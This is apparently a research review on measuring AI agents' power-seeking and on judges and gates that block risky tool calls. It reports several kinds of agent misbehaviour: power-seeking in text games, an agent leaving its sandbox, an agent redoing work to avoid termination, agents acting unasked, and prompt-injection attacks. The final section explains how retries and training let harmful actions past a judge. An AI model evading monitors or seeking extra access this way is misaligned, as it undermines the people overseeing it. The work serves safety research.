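A goal R gives each state of the world a reward. V\*_R(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onwards, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front stops the result from growing with the length of the future. AUP penalises changes in a similar quantity for a short list of goals.

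Suppose each goal gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, and that state is worth 1/2 on average, so the agent's power is 1/2. An agent that can pick either of two states and stay there gets the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. With nine states its power is 0.9, and with ten it is about 0.91. A second option therefore adds far more power than a tenth option does.

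The result depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to be switched off, the agent has the most power when it is off. But Turner and colleagues show that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Their theorems are about optimal agents, so we can't infer from them how often a trained language model will seek power.

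Another of their results is a problem for scoring tool calls one at a time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. An agent that can create and delete administrator accounts therefore gains almost no power by creating one. It gained the power earlier, when somebody gave it the right to create accounts. People worry about the new account mostly because it might outlast the agent's original one. But if someone can take away the agent's right to create accounts, the agent can no longer move freely between the two states, and the result doesn't apply. So whether creating the account gains power depends on what the company's administrators could do about it, which the tool call doesn't show.

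### Empowerment and where it goes wrong

*Empowerment* is the maximum information that an agent's choice of actions can carry about the state of the world a given number of steps later. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, an agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, but an agent with the key has more because it can soon affect the world outside.

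The two definitions can give different results. Suppose an agent works on machine A or B today and on machine C or D tomorrow. With a restricted account, A leads only to C and B leads only to D. With a full account, A and B each lead to both C and D. The agent's goal is equally likely to be any of the four pairings of a machine today with a machine tomorrow, and the agent scores a point for each machine that matches the goal.

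| | Restricted account | Full account |
|---|---|---|
| Possible routes | A–C, B–D | A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D |
| Empowerment over today's machine | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Empowerment over tomorrow's machine | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Best achievable score, averaged over the goals | 1.5 | 2 |

Empowerment is the same for both accounts because on each day the agent has two machines to choose from. But the full account lets the agent make the two choices independently, which raises the average score. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses a similar abstract case to argue that average achievable value is the better measure. It also suggests that measuring empowerment over whole paths might fix the problem. In the example, the restricted account would then have one bit of empowerment and the full account would have two.

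Amodei and colleagues raised the more basic objection that empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings and ignores how much the outcome matters. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. If someone in the room writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is as high as possible, even if nobody reads the notes. Penalising empowerment could also lead an agent to smash a vase to remove its own option of smashing it later.

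Averaging over random goals values a choice between two states at 2/3 whether the states are "a million houses lit or dark" or "a lamp on or off", so it doesn't solve the problem of the button. To distinguish the two cases, the designer has to include goals that depend on the houses. A language model can already take into account that people care about electricity, which is the best argument for asking one to judge power. The model doesn't have to calculate either quantity, but it needs information about what the agent could do after the call.

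*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's power in a given state more simply, as the set of tools available to it there. Its system runs on the server that supplies the tools. When the agent proposes a call, a trained language model predicts the state that would follow and labels it safe, critical or unsafe. In a critical state, nothing is wrong yet, but some available action could lead to catastrophe. The system blocks calls predicted to lead to an unsafe state. It allows calls predicted to lead to a critical state but withholds the dangerous tools at the next step. In one example, an agent logs in as an administrator and can then turn off the firewall to keep its access. Without the firewall tool, it opens only the ports it needs.

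This avoids having to decide whether the administrator login was itself excessive. But it limits power only where the model predicts a disaster, so an agent could still collect a lot of access that looks harmless. The model's training data was also built on the tools of two safety benchmarks, ToolEmu and AgentHarm, and a company's own tools may behave differently.

### Power in text adventures

The largest body of labelled examples comes from games. MACHIAVELLI (Pan et al., 2023) contains 134 text adventures with more than 572,000 scenes. The 2026 trial of a calibrated penalty also used it. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu et al., 2025) describes how MACHIAVELLI defines power and reports newer experiments on it.

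The benchmark defines power as the ability to influence the state of the world, but the annotation questions are narrower. They cover the physical impact of the player's actions in the scene for physical power, their economic impact for economic power, and, for social power, how much direct influence the player exerts on other characters and on how many. A fourth question covers the well-being of everyone present. An agent's total power is the sum of these scores over all the scenes it passes through, averaged over several playthroughs.

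These questions mostly measure power that the player uses. By a literal reading, a character who copies the key to the treasury would score nothing until the money is gone, because copying the key has no economic impact. The labels are therefore closer to impact than to the power gain a gate needs to judge.

Mujtaba and colleagues trained a small language model, ModernBERT, as a separate classifier for each kind of label. They dropped training examples on which crowd workers had not reached a consensus, so the classifiers learned from the clearer cases. They tested the classifiers against the benchmark's gold-standard labels, which combine the answers of several experts. The last column below is calculated from the recall and F1 scores they report.

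| Label | Accuracy | Labelled choices found (recall) | F1 | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 89.0% | 89.1% | 0.453 | about 30% |
| Physical | 89.3% | 85.0% | 0.192 | about 11% |
| Social | 90.3% | 86.6% | 0.253 | about 15% |

All three classifiers score well on accuracy and recall, but roughly nine in ten flags for physical power were false alarms because, by these figures, only about 1.5% of choices carried that label. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this, since an overcautious player does little harm in a game, but the false alarms would matter in a gate on an agent's actions.

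They then used the classifiers to steer agents that reinforcement learning had trained to score points. At each choice, the steered agent mixes two sets of probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_points(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

P_points favours actions that earn points, P_classifier favours actions that the classifier considers free of the unwanted property, and α sets the balance between them. The comparison included an agent with an "artificial conscience", a method from Pan and colleagues that lowers the value of an action during training if a model predicts too much harm. Llama 2 7B, an older and fairly small language model, was also prompted to play, with and without an instruction to be a good and moral person. Points are a percentage of those available, averaged over ten games. Power scores are relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100.

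| Agent | Points | Physical | Money | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 173 | 151 | 167 |
| Artificial conscience in training | 27.7 | 109 | 113 | 102 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 97 | 91 | 87 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 89 | 92 | 58 |
| Llama 2, plain prompt | 12.8 | 100 | 103 | 99 |
| Llama 2, moral prompt | 12.4 | 100 | 97 | 84 |
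| Oracle using the true labels | 13.1 | 56 | 39 | 31 |

Training for points alone made the agent far more power-seeking than random play, and model judgements reduced this. With steering, however, the agent lost nearly half its points at α = 0.5 and did no better than chance at α = 1. The artificial conscience kept 93% of the points and still removed most of the extra power. Mujtaba and colleagues prefer steering because it needs no retraining and a developer can adjust it afterwards, but on these numbers I would choose the conscience if retraining were possible.

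The classifiers' mistakes probably explain part of the gap between the steered agents and the oracle, which chose actions using the true labels. The gap was widest for money, where the steered agents' improvement was not statistically significant because scores varied so much between games. The classifiers can also steer an agent toward power. When Mujtaba and colleagues did this with the agent that had a conscience, its social score rose from 102 to as much as 135.

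In these games, actions that gain power tend to involve killing, injury or theft, so a model can identify them fairly well by looking for these harms. That clue is missing in office work, where an agent that asks for a wider access token usually does so politely and for a plausible reason.

### Estimating empowerment from an agent's behaviour

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, tried to measure empowerment directly from records of what agents do. They replaced the theoretical maximum with the influence that an agent exerts in practice:

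effective empowerment = average of log₂ [P(later state | state, action) / P(later state | state)]

If logging in raises the chance of later reaching the sales panel from 25% to 50%, and the agent does reach it, that outcome contributes one bit. Nobody can count these probabilities for web pages, because the same situation can be worded in endless ways. Song and colleagues instead convert the text into lists of numbers and train a network to pick out the real later page from pages from other runs. The network scores each page with and without the agent's action as input, and the difference between the two scores is the estimate.

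In a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where exact values are available, the empowerment estimates put states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. The most relevant test for a judge was on a shopping site's administration pages, where the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure is also an indication of how large the estimation error is. The difference came mostly from passwords. It was not statistically significant for usernames, where only 22 entries were invalid.

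This is good evidence that a gain in access can be measured even when no one has told the system what a password is. But the agent needed to log in to do its job, and the estimate would be just as high for a stolen password, so a gate would still need another way to determine whether the agent was allowed the access. The method also needs many recorded runs before it can score anything, so it is better suited to reviewing logs than to stopping an unfamiliar call.

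In a customer-service test, small models made up many different invalid tool calls and got back many different error messages. Their measured empowerment was therefore higher than that of a more capable model, although they controlled nothing. This resembles the case of the person who writes down everything the agent does. In another test, Qwen2.5-32B was supposed to use a copy of Reddit inside a sandbox, but in 43 of 106 runs it went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat its high empowerment score as inflated because the agent was failing its task. But a score used to detect power gain should be high when an agent leaves its sandbox.

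They also tested whether a language model could estimate empowerment, by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a definition of it and statistics on the moves available in each state. Its scores were 10 to 25 times too high, whereas the trained estimator was within 28% of the direct calculation. I don't think this counts heavily against prompted judges. The prompt set a scale of 0 to 10 and gave 3.25 and 4.80 as examples of good answers, while the true averages in these games were a fraction of a bit. A gate can work with inflated scores if they are in the right order, and we can't tell from the size of the overestimate whether these were. But such scores shouldn't be read as measurements in bits.

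### Judging commands on a Linux machine

*SysAdmin* comes closest to testing impact judges on real tool calls. Azarm and colleagues had seven models do ordinary administration tasks in a sandbox, ten per run, and varied whether the instructions threatened termination or mentioned oversight. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged all 2,800 completed tasks, using the instructions, every command and the agent's stated reasoning. It checked for five kinds of power-seeking: self-preservation, greater autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to the environment, and concealment.

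The judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%. People reviewed the flags and rejected 11, so 78% were right. This rate is much better than in the text games, but it followed some tuning. Early versions flagged too much, and Azarm and colleagues rewrote the prompts until the judge stopped flagging unneeded administrator rights where using them was standard practice. That convention is sensible for a busy system administrator, but a bank might want those cases flagged.

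The share of power-seeking that the judge missed is unknown. People checked a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed and agreed with every verdict, and the study then assumed that the rest were harmless too. If, for example, they had checked 300 tasks and found no power-seeking, 1% of the passed tasks, or about 27, could still have involved it. With the 40 cases that people confirmed, the judge would then have missed 40% of all the power-seeking. In a separate check, the judge flagged all 40 runs in which an agent was instructed to acquire extra privileges and persist despite termination signals, but those are the easiest cases to catch.

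Some verdicts depended on the agent's explanation. Under threat of termination if its pass rate fell below 70%, Claude Opus 4.6 went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier and wrote that it was trying to get above the threshold. The judge could classify this as self-preservation because the agent stated its motive. A judge that receives only the tool calls, as in Anthropic's design, would have had to infer that motive from the extra repair work. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the agents, often started the next task in the queue before anyone had asked. Azarm and colleagues concluded that some of the behaviour the judge had flagged came from confusion about instructions rather than intent. This distinction may not matter much for a gate, since unneeded access is a risk whether an agent took it deliberately or by mistake.

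No published test seems to have people and models rate the same real tool calls for power gain, separately from damage and before the calls run, with enough serious cases to measure a miss rate. *SysAdmin* judged whole tasks afterwards, the text games contain no tool calls, and the empowerment estimates don't use human ratings of power. A useful test would include matched pairs, such as the same request for administrator rights in one task that needs them and another that doesn't. A judge that reacts only to the word "administrator" would get one of the two wrong.

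## Trials of judges that can block an action

Comparing a judge's ratings with people's ratings shows whether the judge is right, but not what happens when a gate acts on its ratings. A trial of a gate can measure how much harm it prevents, how often the agent still finishes its task, and how often a person has to approve something. A gate can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. For example, a gate that blocks every tool call prevents all harm and never interrupts anyone, but the agent gets nothing done. Researchers have mostly measured task success, because existing test suites already score it.

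### When stepping in helps

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, worked out when interrupting an agent raises its success rate. They compared an agent working alone with the same agent under a critic, a model that watches each step and intervenes when it predicts failure. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and d the share of the agent's successes that the critic turns into failures. Then

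change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive only when

p > d / (r + d)

With r = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the threshold failure rate is one third. An agent that fails half its tasks gains 5 percentage points (0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1). An agent that fails a fifth of its tasks loses 4 points under the same critic, because there are fewer failures to rescue and more successes to spoil.

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small critic on 7,636 steps from past runs, each labelled by whether the run succeeded. On new tasks, it rated a failing example as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The table gives each agent's success rate without the critic, in percent, followed in brackets by the change in percentage points with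 the best of four versions of the critic.

| Test | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several searches) | 57.0 (−2.3) | 70.3 (0.0) | 64.0 (−25.5) |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 18.9 (−4.4) | 34.4 (−4.4) | 46.7 (−30.0) |
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 5.8 (+2.8) | 14.7 (+1.1) | 16.1 (+0.5) |

The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. A pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks had predicted this for Qwen. The agent failed 89% of them, which was above the 82% threshold calculated from an r of about 0.12 and a d of about 0.56. The estimate of d is uncertain because the agent solved only about five of the tasks without the critic.

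On HotPotQA, the damage came from interruptions at the start, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. It treated the interruption as a sign that it was wrong, dropped the answer and began searching. Qwen succeeded 57% of the time without interruptions, 51% with the critic at its usual threshold, and 49% when interrupted at random as often as the critic interrupted it. Even a critic that predicted failure perfectly would have added only 4 to 8 points. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that an agent's reaction to being interrupted matters more than the critic's accuracy.

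This critic predicts failure, not impact, and it did the most damage on questions whose wrong answers needed no undoing. The formula also gives a wrong answer the same weight as a deleted database. A company may accept losing five completed tasks in a hundred if that saves its only copy of its invoices. An impact gate should also spoil fewer good runs, because it would not need to interrupt harmless searches. When d is larger than r, Vasudev and colleagues prefer to run the agent several times instead and keep the best attempt, but this doesn't work for irreversible actions, because a second attempt can't restore what the first one deleted.

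### Searching for an undo

*POLAR* tests gates on agents that change records. It uses τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. The reward depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state. The trial compares four set-ups:

- no gate;
- a critic that uses GPT-4o-mini and makes two model calls for each proposed change;
- a registry that lists a compensating action for each tool;
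- POLAR's own gate, which searches hand-written rules for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed one.

The critic is adapted from InferAct, a method for checking whether an agent has strayed from its task. The older prompt, which asks for a one-word answer of REVERSIBLE or IRREVERSIBLE, was not used for these results.

POLAR's rules fall into five tiers. In the scores, w is the rule writer's confidence in the rule (above 0 and up to 1), and "loss" is the part of the effect that remains after compensation.

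| Tier | What the rule states | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another tool exactly reverses the call | w | Restoring a field to its old value |
| 2 | The call can be undone while a condition holds | w, or 0 if the condition fails | Changing the bags on a reservation |
| 3 | Another call compensates for it | w × (1 − loss) | Changing flights and paying the price difference |
| 4 | The call uses something up for good | 0 | Spending a single-use certificate |
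| 5 | The call has an effect outside the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate |

A compensating call with w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, for instance, scores 0.855. If an undo takes several steps, its score is that of the weakest step:

score of the sequence = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …)

The gate blocks a call if it finds no complete undo sequence or if the best one scores below 0.80. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one with scores of 1, 0.99 and 0.81 passes with 0.81, and adding a step that nobody can undo lowers its score to 0. Small losses don't add up, so ten compensations that each leave a fee unpaid score the same as one. The gate makes no model calls while the agent works, and it never runs the undo sequence to check that it works.

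The results for one of the smallest and one of the strongest of the six agents are typical:

| Agent and tasks | No gate | Critic | Registry | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 0.351 | 0.393 | 0.440 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.111 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, airline | 0.660 | 0.527 | 0.572 | 0.541 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, retail | 0.383 | 0.349 | 0.193 | 0.173 |

On airline tasks, every gate helped the weak agent and hurt the strong one. Across 18 comparisons (six agents on three kinds of task), POLAR earned more reward than no gate in eight and the critic did in nine, so neither method has a clear advantage over the other or over having no gate.

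The intervention formula helps explain the pattern. If b is an agent's success rate without a gate, so that p = 1 − b, the formula becomes

change = r − (r + d) × b

This is a straight line, and *POLAR* reports lines fitted to the six agents' results. For airline tasks, the line is 0.37 − 0.76b. If r and d were the same for every agent, r would be 0.37 and d would be 0.39, and the gate would help agents that fail more than about half their tasks. Under the same assumption, the retail line, 0.06 − 0.67b, would mean that the gate rescued 6% of failing runs and spoiled 61% of good ones. These estimates are rough because each line is based on only six agents, and *POLAR* cautions against using the lines to decide where to deploy the gate. But they fit what the gate did in the retail tasks, where it often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods because these had effects outside the system,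 even though many customers had presumably asked for them.

The airline gains may have little to do with reversibility either. The airline rules contain no exact inverses, so the gate blocked nearly every change when the researchers switched off the other tiers. Qwen3-8B still gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full rules in the same set of experiments. This is probably because a weak agent often makes changes the airline's policy forbids, so blocking nearly everything leaves the database correct more often.

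Reward can't show how much harm the gate prevented. The gate blocked 1,745 calls in the trial, and nobody labelled them as harmful or harmless. Reward might be high because the gate blocked dangerous calls or because it blocked useless ones, and it might be low even if a few refusals were very valuable.

### Telling the agent what is wrong

Vasudev and colleagues' critic usually gave the agent a general warning or another try. JevAct, a gate described in *Think Before You Act* (2026), returns the specific reason for its objection. Before deployment, a language model turns a company's written policy into short programs and yes-or-no questions. When the agent proposes to change a record, the programs check facts in the data, such as dates and amounts. Questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed a cancellation, go to Kev, a model that outputs only a probability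 for each permitted answer.

If a check fails, the gate discards the call and tells the agent which condition the call broke. The agent can revise the call twice, but after that its next proposal runs unchecked. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it also lets a persistent agent get a forbidden call through. On telecom tasks, a second check runs when the agent is about to give up and lists the troubleshooting steps the agent hasn't tried.

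The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of the agents solved in all three of their runs.

| Agent | Telecom, no gate | Telecom, JevAct | Airline, no gate | Airline, JevAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4 | 17.5 | 36.0 | 46.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.9 | 51.8 | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5 | 80.7 | 72.0 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.5 | 68.4 | 68.0 | 66.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.6 | 82.5 | not tested | not tested |

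All eight agents tested on telecom tasks improved, some by far more than the 4 to 8 points that Vasudev and colleagues calculated as the limit for perfect failure prediction on HotPotQA. That limit seems to apply to vague interruptions of agents answering questions, not to every intervention. But the main failure on telecom tasks was giving up too early, so much of the gain probably came from making agents persist, which is unrelated to stopping dangerous actions. The gain also disappeared when a different model played the customer (a change of −1.8 points, 95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4).

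Airline tasks are a better test of a gate because JevAct checks only changes to records there. In a single run of 50 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 50% with no gate, 57% with Kev's questions alone, 68% with the programs alone and 72% with both. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary code, and adding the judge to the code solved about two more tasks. Flagging every change once, without checking it, left GPT-4.1 at 50%. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, however, random flags raised success as much as the full gate did, so the improvement may have come entirely from the chance to reconsider.

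A judge can only catch errors that its questions cover. Of 101 incorrect calls in the development data, 42 broke none of JevAct's conditions, because the conditions came from company policy and not from what the customer wanted. For example, an agent can cancel the wrong reservation without breaking company policy.

*InferAct* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) uses a judge that infers the agent's apparent task from its actions, compares it with the user's request, and alerts a person if the two don't match. In one example, a user wants blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches and the agent chooses custom-sized ones. The judge runs only before actions that a developer has marked as risky, such as "Buy Now" in an online shop or heating an object in a simulated kitchen.

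Fang and colleagues tested three judge models, all now old, on three kinds of task. InferAct separated correct from incorrect runs better than the alternatives in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. On shopping tasks with Llama 3 70B, its macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) was 0.619, compared with 0.289 when the researchers simply asked the same model whether the run was correct. GPT-4 Turbo, generally the strongest of the three models, did worse than Llama on shopping and household tasks. It raised needless concerns, such as whether a cup had a drink in it before the agent heated it. The phone and website judges raised similar false alarms.

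They then measured how much the alerts helped the agent. Flagged runs went to a reviewer, who could look at no more than half the tasks. The agent used the reviewer's feedback on its next attempt. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| | Shopping | HotPotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, no feedback | 30.0 | 57.3 | 64.9 |
| Feedback when a simple judge raised an alert | 37.3 | 66.7 | 79.9 |
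| Feedback when InferAct raised an alert | 47.7 | 70.7 | 85.1 |
| Feedback on every task | 57.0 | 80.6 | 87.3 |

InferAct made good use of the reviewer's limited time, particularly on household tasks, where it came close to the result of reviewing everything. The comparison with the first attempt is less informative because GPT-4 Turbo, which stood in for the human reviewer, could see the correct result when it wrote its feedback, and so gave the agent hints about the answer. When the feedback after InferAct's alerts was only "correct" or "incorrect", success on shopping tasks reached just 35.7%. A real reviewer who notices that a purchase looks odd but doesn't know the right product would probably help less than the results in the table imply.

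### What it takes to restore the earlier state

These trials mostly take for granted that someone knows which actions are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tried to write this down for real tools. Their system, Reversibility Classes, looks up each tool call in a registry of 536 tools and applies fixed rules to the arguments, with no model involved at run time. Each call gets one of five classes:

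| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Run |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Run, then notify someone |
| R2 | A further action can compensate at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can reverse or compensate for the effect | Never run without approval |

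Changes to access rights and credentials count as R3 even if they are easy to reverse, so a new administrator account would need approval. A tool that isn't in the registry gets R4 unless trusted information from its maker supports a lower class.

For an action to qualify as R1, three conditions must hold:

1. Someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The agent, or whoever it acts for, already has the authority to write that state back without help.
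3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The same command, `DROP TABLE orders_2022`, can pass or fail each condition depending on the circumstances. It fails the first if there is no backup, the second if only the database administrator can restore backups, and the third if another company's software reads the table every hour and has already acted on its absence.

In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, whether closing a browser tab could be undone depended on the browser, the type of text field, and whether the page had been saving the text. They typed text into a form, closed the tab, and reopened it to see if the text came back. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox, but in Safari it came back only if the page had been saving it. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. Differences in settings and test methods may explain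 part of this variation.

Undoing an agent's action can destroy work that other people have done since, even when it restores the starting state exactly. In one test, an agent edited a file, a colleague then changed a different paragraph, and the software undid the agent's edit by restoring a saved copy, which also erased the colleague's change. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both sets of changes, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file alone for a person to sort out. Later work was also lost in a small database, where dropping a table that the agent had created deleted a row that someone had since added. A saved copy alone therefore doesn't justify letting an agent act without asking.

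The classes are only as reliable as the registry. Sufi reviewed 150 of its entries and reached a rating for 148. Only 75 of these ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower. For 139 of them, he approved an AI system's suggestions in batches, so Waghmare and Sufi don't present the 51% match rate as a measure of accuracy or independent agreement. Many of the differences came from questions the definitions leave open, such as whether an automatic notification counts as someone outside having seen the change. Somebody still has to settle such questions, though a fixed registry makes the choices consistent and easy to inspect.

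### Dangerous actions stopped and approvals requested

Waghmare and Sufi also estimated what their gate would have done in 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs came from τ²-bench and AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those attacks to a particular action. They compared the gate with two simpler rules: requiring approval before every action that writes data, and requiring it only before the most severe actions.

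| Gate | Attack actions that would need approval | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe actions only | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Every write | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with session tracking | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The gate caught 11 more attacks with only nine more requests, but all 11 depend on treating web page fetches as a way to send data out. An agent can leak data by putting it in the address of a page it fetches. Once the agent has read data in a session, the gate therefore treats any call that could send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. When Waghmare and Sufi treated fetching a page as ordinary reading, the number of attacks caught fell back to 18. The result is good evidence for watching where data can leave, but much weaker evidence about reversibility ratings themselves.

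Each of the last two rules leads to many requests, about 1.6 per harmless run. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Waghmare and Sufi report that the rules didn't reduce the burden on users.

Yang measured how a model judge changes this balance, using fixed scenarios instead of a live agent. AgentTrust first applies 170 hand-written rules. In the combined version, any action that the rules don't block also goes to DeepSeek-V3, and the stricter of the two verdicts wins. These are the results on 630 scenarios, 344 of which should have been blocked:

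| Gate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 6.4% | 2.1% | 2 milliseconds |
| Judge alone | 1.7% | 3.2% | 1.3 seconds |
| Rules and judge together | 0.3% | 4.8% | 9 milliseconds overall (about 2 milliseconds if the rules block, about 1.6 seconds if the judge is asked) |

The two methods made different mistakes, so together they missed only one dangerous action, while the rules alone missed 22 and the judge alone missed six. However, the combination also raised the false alarms of both. Yang found that the judge tended to flag routine commands, such as copying files to a test server, because it lacked information about what was normal for the project. The rules would probably do worse on new scenarios, since he had added some of them after seeing what earlier versions missed in this set.

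More than half of these scenarios were dangerous, so the combination looks better here than it would in ordinary use. Suppose ten calls in 10,000 are dangerous and the error rates stay the same. The rules alone would miss 0.6 dangerous calls on average and raise about 210 false alarms. Adding the judge would reduce the misses to 0.03 but increase the false alarms to about 480. An engineer would deal with roughly 440 more false alarms for each additional dangerous call caught. That is worthwhile if the call would destroy the invoices but not if it would delete a scratch file, and the miss rate does not distinguish between the two. In a small pilot, consulting the judge only when the rules already gave some reason for suspicion kept about 80% of the reduction in misses with about 30% of the extra false alarms.

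Neither set of figures measures how much harm was prevented. Nobody stopped a running agent, so the results don't show whether people would have refused the actions, or whether the agent would have found another route after a refusal. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, only 13.6% refused a plainly dangerous command. If people guarding their own systems refused at the same rate, which is probably too pessimistic, they would have stopped about four of the 29 attack actions that Waghmare and Sufi's gate would have referred to them.

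## What happens when an agent is optimised against its judge

A judge's miss rate in a test applies only to the actions in that test. An agent that tries many actions and keeps the ones that pass will collect more of the judge's mistakes than the miss rate suggests. Experiments show that this process can badly mislead language-model judges. But no published study seems to have tested an agent optimised against a judge of impact or reversibility, so the evidence comes from judges of other things, such as medical answers and contract reviews.

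### How selection multiplies errors

Suppose a judge lets through 2% of harmful actions. An agent that proposes one harmful action has a 2% chance of getting it past the judge. If the judge refuses and the agent tries another version, it gets another chance. With 20 versions, each with an independent 2% chance, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33

Retrying lets more harmful actions through even when the judge's accuracy stays the same, because one wrong approval in twenty tries is enough. Suppose an agent proposes something harmful in ten of 1,000 tasks, and the judge wrongly approves 2% of harmful proposals. If the agent never retries, 0.2 harmful actions run on average. If it tries up to 20 versions each time, 3.3 run, about 17 times as many.

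Selection also inflates the scores of the changes that pass. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates this effect for changes to an agent. Suppose a change makes the agent 1 point worse, and the measured score is right on average but has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a developer keeps only changes that appear to help, about 16% of these harmful changes pass. Their scores are on average 1.53 points too high, so they appear to improve the agent by about half a point.

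*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how a checker's errors affect the accuracy of the answers it selects on school mathematics problems. A small model's answers were right 20.9% of the time. When a perfect checker chose from 32 answers to each problem, accuracy rose to 77.2%. Reversing 10% of the checker's verdicts reduced accuracy to 53.1%, which removed more than two fifths of the gain.

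A judge's errors on versions of the same action aren't independent, because the versions share most of what the judge reads. Suppose one in ten kinds of harmful action confuses the judge, which misses that kind 20% of the time and never misses the others. The average miss rate is still 2%. Averaged over all kinds, an agent that tries 20 versions of an action gets at least one past the judge about 10% of the time, instead of the 33% expected if errors were independent. On the confusing kind, however, it succeeds 99% of the time. If training steers the agent towards that kind, the average miss rate is no longer a good guide to how often harmful actions get past the judge.

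The chance of at least one miss can't exceed the number of tries times the miss rate, which is 40% here, no matter how the errors are related. A few tries against an accurate judge therefore add little risk. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves a bound of this form for systems that generate several answers and use a verifier to choose one. The paper also notes that repeated verdicts on one answer aren't independent either, so asking a judge twice protects less than it seems to.

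### Training, retrying and drift

Optimisation against a judge is strongest when the agent is trained on the judge's score, as with the penalty λ × impact. Each update makes actions that scored well more likely, including those that scored well by mistake, and the effect persists in every later session. This can happen even if the agent doesn't understand the judge or intend to mislead it.

Optimising for a judge's score can improve the true reward at first and then reduce it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a calculation with five possible outputs, one of which is bad but gets a high score. Selecting more strongly for the score first raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowered it towards 0.10 as the selection increasingly favoured the bad output.

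Retrying after a refusal usually puts less pressure on the judge, because the agent makes fewer attempts and may remember nothing in the next session. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a gate with fixed rules, refused 141 different actions by one small model, which tried each about 1.9 times. The average was 1.4 when the gate explained what was missing. With explanations, five models also completed more of their refused actions within the rules, for instance by getting the user's confirmation first. The share rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

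Agents make far more attempts against some restrictions than others. In *Permission Denied* (2026), which tested coding agents in locked-down environments, runs that hit the network block recorded 10.5 refusals on average, compared with 1.4 for blocks on privileges. Repeating a call won't get past a fixed restriction, but it may get past a model judge, whose verdict can vary from one run to the next. A gate can prevent this by reusing its first verdict when an agent repeats an identical call.

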